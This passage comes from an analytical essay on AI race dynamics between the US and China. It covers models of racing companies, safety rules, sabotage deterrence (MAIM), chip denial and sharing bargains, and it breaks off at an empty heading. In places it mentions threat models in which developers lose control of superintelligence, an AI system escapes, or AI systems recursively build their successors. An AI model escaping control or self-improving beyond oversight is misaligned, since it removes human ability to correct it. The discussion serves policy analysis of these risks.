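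Gan works out how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it. (When the hazard is small, it is about equal to the probability of catastrophe.) If all the companies decide together, the reduction has to exceed r, the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. If they decide separately, it has to exceed

**Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

where N is the number of companies, κ is how strongly an early arrival raises the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each company counts only its own share of the harm that its speed adds. The rest of the expression is the benefit of taking the prize from the others.

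With three companies, Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. Companies that decide together accept a month of delay if it cuts the hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A company deciding alone requires a cut of about 8.3 points, 33 times as much, and 7.5 of those points come from the contest for the prize. The table gives the resulting risks.

| Who slows down | Length of the takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
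|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 months | 75% |
| One company, to the pace that all three would choose together | 20 months for its competitors | 57% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, for as long as they would choose together | 69 months | 6% |

The figure of 20 months follows from the paper's formula, though the paper doesn't state it. When one of the three companies slows down almost completely, the other two reduce the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 35%, which delays them by only about two months. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would, mostly because the first company has nearly stopped adding to the risk.

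The 12-month limit roughly represents a country with a year's lead over a foreign rival. On these numbers, a year's lead reduces the risk substantially, from 75% to 47%, if every company has to slow down. But most of the possible benefit comes from three further years of delay, which would outlast such a country's lead. This supports Lifland's view that the American lead is too short, although Gan took several inputs from the group where Lifland works.

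The 75% is that group's judgement about one scenario, not a measurement. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research and chose κ to match, so the model can't be evidence that the contest is that strong. If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. Slowing down helps in both versions because safety researchers learn over time. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems. Amodei makes the same point when he asks what companies would do with the extra time.

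Spending more on safety without limiting speed achieves less in this model. If every company put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, they would race faster and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

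The risk also rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four. If denial removed a Chinese company from a four-way race, the risk would fall only to 75%, because three American companies would still be competing. This stretches the model, since a Chinese company would differ from the others in more than nationality. In their model of firms racing to AGI, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. Gan reports that this shifts resources towards speed.

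In 2026, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied whether two firms can keep to a slower pace when neither trusts the other. By Gan's account, the firms race for ever if the risk of disaster is low, but a high risk rules this out. A slower pace is harder to sustain when the firms can hide what their systems can do, which is a reason to take Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators seriously. These outside experts would have the same access as employees and could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators.

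Gan's paper also finds that if all the companies published their discoveries at once, none could get ahead and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But publishing conflicts with denying rivals access, because China could read the discoveries too. A government that wants to keep its lead therefore can't use openness to reduce competition at home, and has to rely on rules and inspections.

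### Whether seeking a lead removes safeguards

Critics object that a state must first win the lead it promises to use for safety. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would itself greatly increase the risk of catastrophe and make it harder for safety research to succeed. They also doubt that winning would let a country dominate the losers completely. If they are right, the state increases the danger by pursuing a lead that may benefit it less than it expects.

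This objection is strongest against a leader that widens the gap by speeding up. A leader that slows its rival with chip controls does not have to rush its own companies, so in principle it can gain time without giving up safety. In practice, officials who want to deny China chips often also want American companies to move faster, for the same reasons.

The resulting policy reflects what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes more secure by dropping safety rules to win. He thinks this belief rests on three false promises: that the lead will last, that rules slow innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer. On innovation, he replies that clear rules can speed companies up because they then know what they will be liable for. He draws much of his evidence for this from environmental regulation, where companies knew far more about the harm they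 had to prevent than AI developers do.

Abiri is more convincing on how politicians and companies use the race to argue against regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was needed to keep the United States from losing the AI race to China. Two months earlier, OpenAI had told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Vice President Vance had warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Fear of China weakened the case for rules but did not prevent them. The ban did not become law, and California and New York went on to pass safety laws for the largest developers.

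A company that seeks the lead for the sake of safety faces a similar objection. Amodei wants to make careful practices attractive enough that competitors copy them, and he thinks this works best for the leading company. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to be careful. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic's own standards are inadequate. Amodei accepts that Anthropic could set a good example from second place.

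### What safety rules cost the leader

Abiri's opponents assume that safety rules cause long delays. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander tried to estimate the burden. He considered the laws that American states were then debating, which would make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties. He guessed that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that its next large model might cost to train. People who worked at AI companies told him that 1% was more realistic once staff time and delays were included. He allowed another 1% for future rules on outside audits and chip tracking.

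Alexander started from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he thought was worth a lead of one to two years. Rules that added 2% to the cost of training would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the compute advantage, as his figures imply, the rules would shorten it by three to six days.

Chip policy would make a far bigger difference. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much with smuggling. Selling China advanced chips would cut the ratio to about 2 to 1. He points out that some officials who oppose safety rules in order to beat China have also supported those sales.

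He also thinks the rules might help America stay ahead. Security that keeps an AI system from escaping also keeps spies out, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. A small accident could lead to a panic and much heavier regulation, so light rules that prevent such an accident may save time.

If Alexander is even roughly right, the leader can have these rules without a large lead, and it doesn't have to drop them to keep one. But his estimate does not cover the slowdowns proposed in 2026. Anthropic's six-week delay lasted at least seven times as long as the six days he estimated. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build its successor. People and older models could continue the research during the wait, so the rule would delay a company by less than the full 60 to 90 days, but probably by more than a few days.

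Parrack argues that the United States also has room to slow down. He puts its total advantage in compute at about nine to one, and estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. He thinks this makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally good models, because researchers can't usefully run everything in parallel. American companies could therefore match China's speed with a fraction of their compute and use much of the rest for safety. They might lose no time overall if a steadier pace prevented accidents like those that stopped OpenAI.

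The best case for denial as a safety policy is that chip controls help preserve a lead that the leading state could use to slow down for safety. But a company that moved most of its compute to safety on its own would fall behind its American competitors long before it fell behind China, so the government would have to make them all do it. Trump's administration has so far preferred voluntary audits, and its supporters in Congress fought state-level rules that, by Alexander's estimate, would shorten the lead by less than a week. Even if they believed the lead was large, they would have to change their minds about much else before using months of it for safety.

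## How a trailing state may try to stop the leader

A trailing state can try to hold the leader back instead of taking more risks with its own AI. It might steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres, cut off materials its industry needs, or go to war. A state with no chance of catching up gains little by developing its own systems carelessly, but it may have more reason than a close competitor to attack the leader's.

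### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement would usually leave both better off than fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why states sometimes fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other, since each has reason to bluff about its strength and resolve. Or they may understand each other perfectly but not trust each other to keep an agreement, because no higher authority will enforce it. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

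He compared it to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot without a sheriff to enforce it. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other for breaking the promise.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of commitment problem. A state about to become much weaker might accept a settlement today, but its rival will have no reason to honour the terms after the shift. If the weakening state expects this, it may fight while it still has a chance. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual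 task. The first state to build it might gain power faster than any state has before.

### When acting now beats waiting

Suppose that two states share 100 points' worth of security and influence, and that the trailing state has 40. If the leader comes to dominate, it will leave the trailing state with 5. Let w be the chance that the trailing state keeps its 40 points by waiting, because it catches up, and s the chance that it keeps them by attacking the leader's data centres. The attack also costs it c points in retaliation, whether or not it works. Waiting is then worth 5 + 35w and attacking is worth 5 + 35s − c, so attacking pays when

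**35(s − w) > c**

| Case (invented numbers) | w | s | c | Value of waiting | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little hope of catching up | 10% | 60% | 10 | 8.5 | 16 |
| Fair hope of catching up | 40% | 60% | 10 | 19 | 16 |
| Little hope, fierce retaliation | 10% | 60% | 20 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Little hope, unreliable attack | 10% | 25% | 10 | 8.5 | 3.75 |
| Little hope, unreliable but cheap sabotage | 10% | 25% | 2 | 8.5 | 11.75 |

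If denial cut the trailing state's chance of catching up from 40% to 10%, the state would move from the second case to the first, where attacking is the better option. But denial might also make an attack less likely to work, because the state would have weaker AI for hacking.

In the first case, the leader could try to prevent the attack by promising to leave its rival 25 points. If the trailing state believed this, waiting would be worth 26.5 points to it, much more than attacking. If an attack also took 10 points from the leader, the leader would be better off too, since it could expect 73.5 points if it kept its promise and 64 after an attack. But the trailing state knows that once the leader dominated, it could take another 20 points at no risk.

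An advantage from striking first makes peace harder to keep. In Fearon's model, no peaceful settlement can hold if this advantage is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. If a state has a 70% chance of winning when it strikes first and a 30% chance when it strikes second, peace can hold only if those costs are at least 40% of the value of what is at stake. Cyberattacks may create such an advantage, because a state that has secretly broken into a rival's data centre may lose its access if it waits.

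### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended that the United States fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for such a race are also reasons against it. They derive three dangers from two assumptions, which they take from the race's advocates and don't defend. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care most about their own survival.

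The first danger is war. Superintelligence would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it could overcome that state's nuclear deterrent before the state caught up. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories in the hope of keeping the war limited. Rivals would not attack if they did not understand the stakes, but then the leader would have no reason to race them. The leader could try to keep the project secret, but this is unlikely to work for something so large. Rivals might also hold back if they expected to win, but that would require a race too close to leave any time for safety.

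Denial is meant to prevent a close race, but protecting the lead against spies may increase the danger of war. Rivals that can't keep up by stealing the leader's work have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which trailing states regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

The second danger is that the developer loses control of the AI. Progress fast enough to put one state far ahead of the others would leave it little time to develop methods of control, and the race would draw researchers away from that work. The third danger, which remains even if the developer keeps control, is that the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals. This could end the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

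Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (This is the order of payoffs that fits their argument.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so monitoring of an agreement would not have to be perfect.

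The conclusion depends on racing alone being worth only 2 points. If it were worth 9, a state would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better to race even if it were sure its rival would hold back. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence, and expects to rule the world with it, might well put the value that high. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney similarly notes that a United States seeking dominance more than security might accept a risk of war. A study by the American research organisation RAND found that the race to AGI could be a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he thinks winning alone is worth more than a fifth as much as mutual restraint.

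Even a government that only wants to survive may race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers losing control and China building superintelligence equally bad, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%.

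### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the same fears could keep the peace. They predicted that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence alone. A threatened power would start with spying and covert sabotage of the rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Because each power could do this to the others, they expected that none would dare try for a monopoly. They called this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

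Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want governments to tell each other which AI projects they would not tolerate, agree on a ladder of responses, and let rivals check what they are building.

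*Superintelligence Strategy* combines this threat of sabotage, which the great powers would use to restrain each other, with control of chips to restrain everyone else. It recommends that governments track advanced chips and protect model weights, mainly to keep both from terrorists and other rogue actors. It also recommends that the United States make more of its own chips in case of a war over Taiwan.

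This combination works less well when the chip controls are aimed at another great power. MAIM depends on each side's projects staying visible and vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting projects so heavily that a rival would see it as an escalation, and Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want the highest level of computer security. But to keep its lead, the leader has to stop its rival from stealing its models, and defences against theft would also make its work harder to watch and sabotage.

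### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the stability of such a standoff depends on whether each side can see the other's work well enough and can sabotage it. Critics doubt that states can do either. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk and that their proposals would reduce it. Inspections probably would reduce it, but a state that has prepared sabotage in advance can also act faster on a mistaken report.

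Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns AI could cause human extinction, objected that this could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most forecasts it would take months to years, and that a threat can deter without a precise red line. For example, the United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation.

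A leader could also advance so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war, as Delaney points out. Events in 2026 support this objection. In October, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of AI self-improvement had arguably begun, since AI agents already played a crucial part in AI engineering. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged an American AI company in response.

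MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. One problem is that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, which is roughly what it would lose if it ignored the threat and its rival sabotaged the project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. This could buy time, but the two states would then be closer to war. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

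The precedents for sabotage are not very encouraging for a trailing state. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. The Allies were already at war with Germany, and in the other cases a much stronger country attacked a weaker one. In none of these cases did a trailing state sabotage a stronger nuclear power in peacetime. The effects did not always last, either. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

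Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argued that MAIM lacks what makes nuclear deterrence stable, such as a clear red line. In a later review, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works roughly as predicted. It also gives a 17% chance that China acts and the United States doesn't back down, which is a large risk for a policy meant to bring stability. These estimates are one writer's guesses, and Delaney admits that China's decision would depend partly on how it expected America to respond.

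Nuclear weapons may lower the stakes of the contest. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures a nuclear power would take to protect its weapons (his essay is in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). If he is right, a trailing state would keep far more than 5 of its 40 points and would have less reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think either might do so if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

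Some researchers would rather reduce what a state could lose by falling behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States resilient enough to survive a rival's advances, however the race goes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats.

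### China's restrictions on minerals

China has already retaliated by restricting supplies to the United States. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its own limits on exports of chipmaking machines, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced further chip export controls, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

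China then turned to rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and factory machinery. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. It was responding to Trump's new tariffs rather than the chip controls, but the resulting shortage gave it influence over both. Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week in May. When the United States let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of a deal over magnets.

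On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklists to companies at least half owned by those already listed. Ten days later China announced its widest export restrictions yet. They covered five more rare earths and some foreign products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese material. They also set special review for advanced chips and AI with military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and the two governments suspended their newest measures for a year.

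The timing of China's restrictions in December 2024 and October 2025 is good evidence that tighter controls provoke retaliation. Still, China had reportedly held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute over islands in 2010, so it was willing to restrict exports long before the chip controls. It also used the restrictions to bargain, and a government that expected America to dominate it within a few years would hardly have given up its best means of pressure for a one-year truce. There is no sign that the shortages slowed American AI, which depends much more on chips from Taiwan.

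### Whether denial makes an attack more likely

The best-known case of denial leading to war is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from America and had at most about two years' supply in reserve. Its leaders decided to seize oil fields in South-East Asia while they still could, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December to keep the American fleet away.

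China faces no such deadline. A navy burns its oil, but chips work for years, and China can make more of its own. Japan was already at war, and neither side had nuclear weapons. But if the chip shortage hurts China more each year, as Chris McGuire predicts, Beijing could, like Japan, come to think its position will only get worse.

Denial also makes milder alternatives to an attack less useful. Delaney expects that China may see no need for sabotage if it can follow closely behind the United States, if necessary by stealing models. But he adds that without enough chips, China might not be competitive even with the same models. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models.

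This reasoning is most worrying in the case of Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. If China could freely buy those chips, a blockade or invasion that stopped production would hurt it badly. The more thoroughly the United States cuts China off, the less China has to lose relative to the United States, although China's economy would still need the simpler chips Taiwan makes.

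For now, China does not behave like a state about to launch a preventive attack. It turned away American chips to help its own chipmakers, and its plans for AI are mostly about industry and public services. Its behavior could change quickly if Beijing became convinced that an American company was close to superintelligence. China might still decide to wait if it had plenty of chips, since it could hope to follow within months, but a shortage would give it much less reason to hold back.

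## Bargains that pair denial with access or restraint

A leader that only denies a rival advanced AI gives the rival no reason to hold back. The leader could instead withhold the most dangerous technology and offer access to less dangerous AI for as long as the rival stays out of the race. But each side would have to trust the other to keep the bargain, which is the commitment problem again, so the terms have to leave either side worse off if it cheats.

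### How sharing could prevent a race

Stafford and Trager work out such terms in *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper marked preliminary. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not making bombs. In the paper's model, two states research AI. Each discovery has immediate uses, and one discovery, though nobody knows which, will be a breakthrough that settles the contest. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

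Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the trailing state an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. It keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If the leader stops sharing or the trailing state starts researching, the deal ends for good and both states are free to race.

The trailing state gives up its chance of winning the race. In return, it gets useful technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for the research. The leader is certain to win, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

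The leader has a reason to keep sharing because its rival could always go back to racing. The gap never widens, so this threat is as strong after the twentieth discovery as after the first. It disappears only when the leader makes the breakthrough. The bargain therefore solves the commitment problem only until the race ends, and a trailing state that agrees to it must accept whatever the winner does next.

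### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

In one of the paper's examples, winning is worth 1 unit per period forever and losing costs 4. Research costs 1 unit per period, and a state's research does an expected 0.25 units of accidental damage to each side. The table shows who would keep the bargain. The paper does not state the chances of winning, but they follow from its rules.

| Discoveries behind | Trailing state's chance of winning a race | Trailing state prefers to | Leader prefers to | Result |
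|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Race | Share | Race |
| 2 | 24% | Accept the bargain | Share | Bargain |
| 3 | 17% | Accept the bargain | Stop sharing | Race |
| 4 | 12% | Accept the bargain | Stop sharing | Race |

Both sides prefer the bargain only when the trailing state is two discoveries behind. At one behind, the trailing state's chance of winning is too good for it to give up. At three behind, it would gladly accept, but the leader no longer fears it enough to agree. The leader gains 0.45 units per period by withholding a discovery, more than the 0.25 it would lose to its rival's accidents.

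Higher stakes make this bargain easier to reach. If losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 1 unit per period instead of 4, then whatever the gap, the trailing state will accept the bargain but the leader won't share. The leader has less to lose from a race, so it has less reason to share to avoid one.

The gap has to be in a middle range only if discoveries come often, each is unlikely to be the breakthrough, the stakes are high, and the everyday benefits of AI are moderately large. If those benefits are small, a state that is far behind gives up without being offered anything. If they are very large, no gap is safe, because both sides want every discovery for themselves. In the example, if the rival's accidents harm the leader by more than 0.45 units per period, the leader would share with even the most distant rival to stop that rival from experimenting.

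This bargain suits China in one way, since its government seems to want useful AI more than it wants to build AGI first. But the United States may have little to offer. Chinese companies already get part of the benefit of American discoveries through distillation, and they would have to stop their own frontier research to get the rest. The discoveries also belong to American companies, which would expect something in return for giving them to competitors. The model also has no conversion from a gap of two to months of lead, so it can't be used to tell whether China is at the right distance now.

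### Why cash can fail where sharing works

If the leader pays its rival to stay out of the race instead of sharing its discoveries, the gap between them grows. As the rival falls further behind, the leader has less to fear from it and will pay less. Eventually the leader can stop paying, because the rival is too far behind for racing to be worthwhile.

The trailing state can foresee this, so it would return to the race while it still had a chance. The leader can foresee that and would stop paying even earlier. Each side's reason to keep the deal then disappears one step sooner, until neither would agree to it at all. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the trailing state can take the money and keep racing.

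Stafford and Trager find that when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off, sharing works and cash fails. If discoveries are rare, the payments last long enough to be worth accepting, and in some cases only cash works. Cash also has an advantage because a rival that has fallen far behind is less able to rejoin the race if something unexpected happens.

Sharing does not always require good monitoring. In one version of the model, the trailing state can do research in secret, but an accident would reveal it. It may still prefer to be honest if the breakthrough is distant or accidents are severe. In another version, the trailing state can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. This can work, but an unlucky leader may have nothing to hand over, and its rival will think it is cheating. The paper doesn't test a bargain in which neither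 side can see what the other is doing, which is closer to the real situation.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nearest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that the draft offered them nothing in return for promising never to acquire them. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the countries that objected could build a bomb within ten years.

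The superpowers revised the 1967 draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the final treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA. All members promise "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The countries with nuclear weapons also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

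Stafford and Trager think this history fits their model. In their account, the superpowers made concessions because some countries were close to building a bomb, and most of the others accepted because they were not close. According to their summary, the historian Dane Swango disagrees. He argues that the United States did not commit to helping members when it joined, and that it shared nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. But he also records that countries without the bomb demanded something in return for signing.

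India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons, although Israel does not admit it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty's offer of civilian technology was therefore not enough to stop the countries that most wanted a bomb.

Civilian nuclear help sometimes made a bomb easier to build. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Several statistical studies cited by Stafford and Trager found that countries receiving such help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of them, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Neither result is strong evidence of cause, because countries that want a bomb have a reason to seek help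 with reactors, and those that don't have little reason to stay out of the treaty. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that most major suppliers responded to India's test by making help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, which persuaded some countries to join.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit their spread, as did American and Soviet promises to defend their allies. But those two powers kept their own weapons and asked weaker countries to do without. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy to the Soviet Union, but offered to give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. Stalin's government refused to leave the Americans with a monopoly in the meantime. Asking China to stay permanently behind in AI is more like that offer than like the treaty.

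Safe AI would also be harder to separate from dangerous AI than nuclear power is from nuclear weapons. A power station's fuel usually needs further processing before anyone can make a bomb from it, and inspectors can watch for that. But the same chips can run hospital software one day and train a hacking model the next.

### Selling China weaker chips

One proposal is to sell China chips that are good enough to use but worse than America's best. Its main supporters in 2026 were Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and Jensen Huang, who was chief executive of Nvidia until November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Lutnick argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell enough chips to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

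Programs written for Nvidia's chips are hard to move to Huawei's, so every Nvidia chip sold in China makes the next one easier to sell. Each sale also takes revenue that Huawei could spend on improving its chips. If China came to depend on American chips, the United States could threaten to stop supplying them in a crisis. Trump seems to accept part of this argument. He said in November that he would not mind selling China no chips, but that "they'll make them themselves".

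The plan's main weakness is that the Chinese government can see its purpose and has refused to cooperate. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese companies had apparently wanted the chips, so the decision to avoid depending on US chips was mostly the government's.

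The sales would also give China more compute immediately, while any dependence would take years to develop. And they would require no restraint in return. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the trailing state loses its access if it races, but a Chinese company could use an H200 to train the most dangerous model it could build.

Renting out compute, or letting Chinese users query American models, would suit a conditional bargain better than selling chips, because the leader can withdraw access at any time but can't take back a chip it has sold. Stafford and Trager mention this kind of access in a footnote as another way to compensate the trailing state. In November 2026, the US government instead restricted chip rentals while still allowing licensed sales of the H200.

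### Chips as a bargaining asset

A second proposal is to withhold chips now and trade them for concessions later. Anthropic's case for a larger American lead relies partly on this kind of leverage. Stafford and Trager see a similar use for denial, since technology a rival can get elsewhere is worth little as a reward. The leader would release chips in stages as the rival accepted limits on its most dangerous work, and stop if the rival broke those limits.

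The United States could tie chip sales to restraint in AI development, but it has mostly used them to bargain over other things. When it let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China in July 2025, it wanted rare-earth magnets in return rather than safer AI. If Washington keeps trading chips for minerals or farm purchases, Beijing has no reason to offer limits on its AI research, which would be a much bigger concession.

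China may also be able to get the chips by waiting. Trump suggested in November 2026 that the United States could sell it Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Few governments would make concessions for something they expected to be allowed to buy anyway. The chips will also be worth less to China as Huawei improves, so a leading state that wants to trade them should probably do it early.

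The leader must also be able to deliver what it promises. Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, and many members of both parties want tighter controls. If Congress wrote those controls into law, the president would have nothing to trade, and a Chinese government that expected this would not make concessions for a promise he might be unable to keep.

### Mutual limits and how to check them

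The third proposal, and the only one that would also restrain the leader, is for both countries to limit their own AI development and check that the other does the same. Eli Lifland thinks a long enough slowdown would probably require this. Dario Amodei also wanted global cooperation, but he wanted the democracies to stay ahead in the meantime.

Most ideas for checking such limits rely on chips, because training a frontier model takes many of them and only a few factories can make them. Yonadav Shavit proposed a detailed scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would pick some chips and check that their snapshots matched the records. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile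 them.

Denying China chips makes limits on AI harder to verify. Whoever owns smuggled chips will not want to show them to inspectors, and denial also encourages China to build a supply chain that foreigners cannot track. A government negotiating limits might have to offer an amnesty for smuggled chips in return for a full count.

How good the checks need to be depends on what a cheat would gain and lose. Suppose that a state gains B if it cheats successfully and loses C, the value of the access the other side gives it, if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is d, cheating doesn't pay as long as

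**d ≥ B/(B + C)**

Using invented values, if the gain from cheating (B) is 8 and the value of access (C) is 4, inspectors must catch at least 67% of cheats. If the access is worth 16 instead, 33% is enough. This is a good argument for combining mutual limits with access to chips or models, because a state with more to lose needs less monitoring. But if cheating could bring a decisive strategic advantage worth 80, inspectors would need to catch 95% of cheats when the access is worth 4, and 83% when it is worth 16.

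Getting either side to agree is the bigger obstacle. Chinese officials suspect that any talk of restraint is a trap to hold them back. Trump voiced the opposite suspicion in September 2026, telling reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

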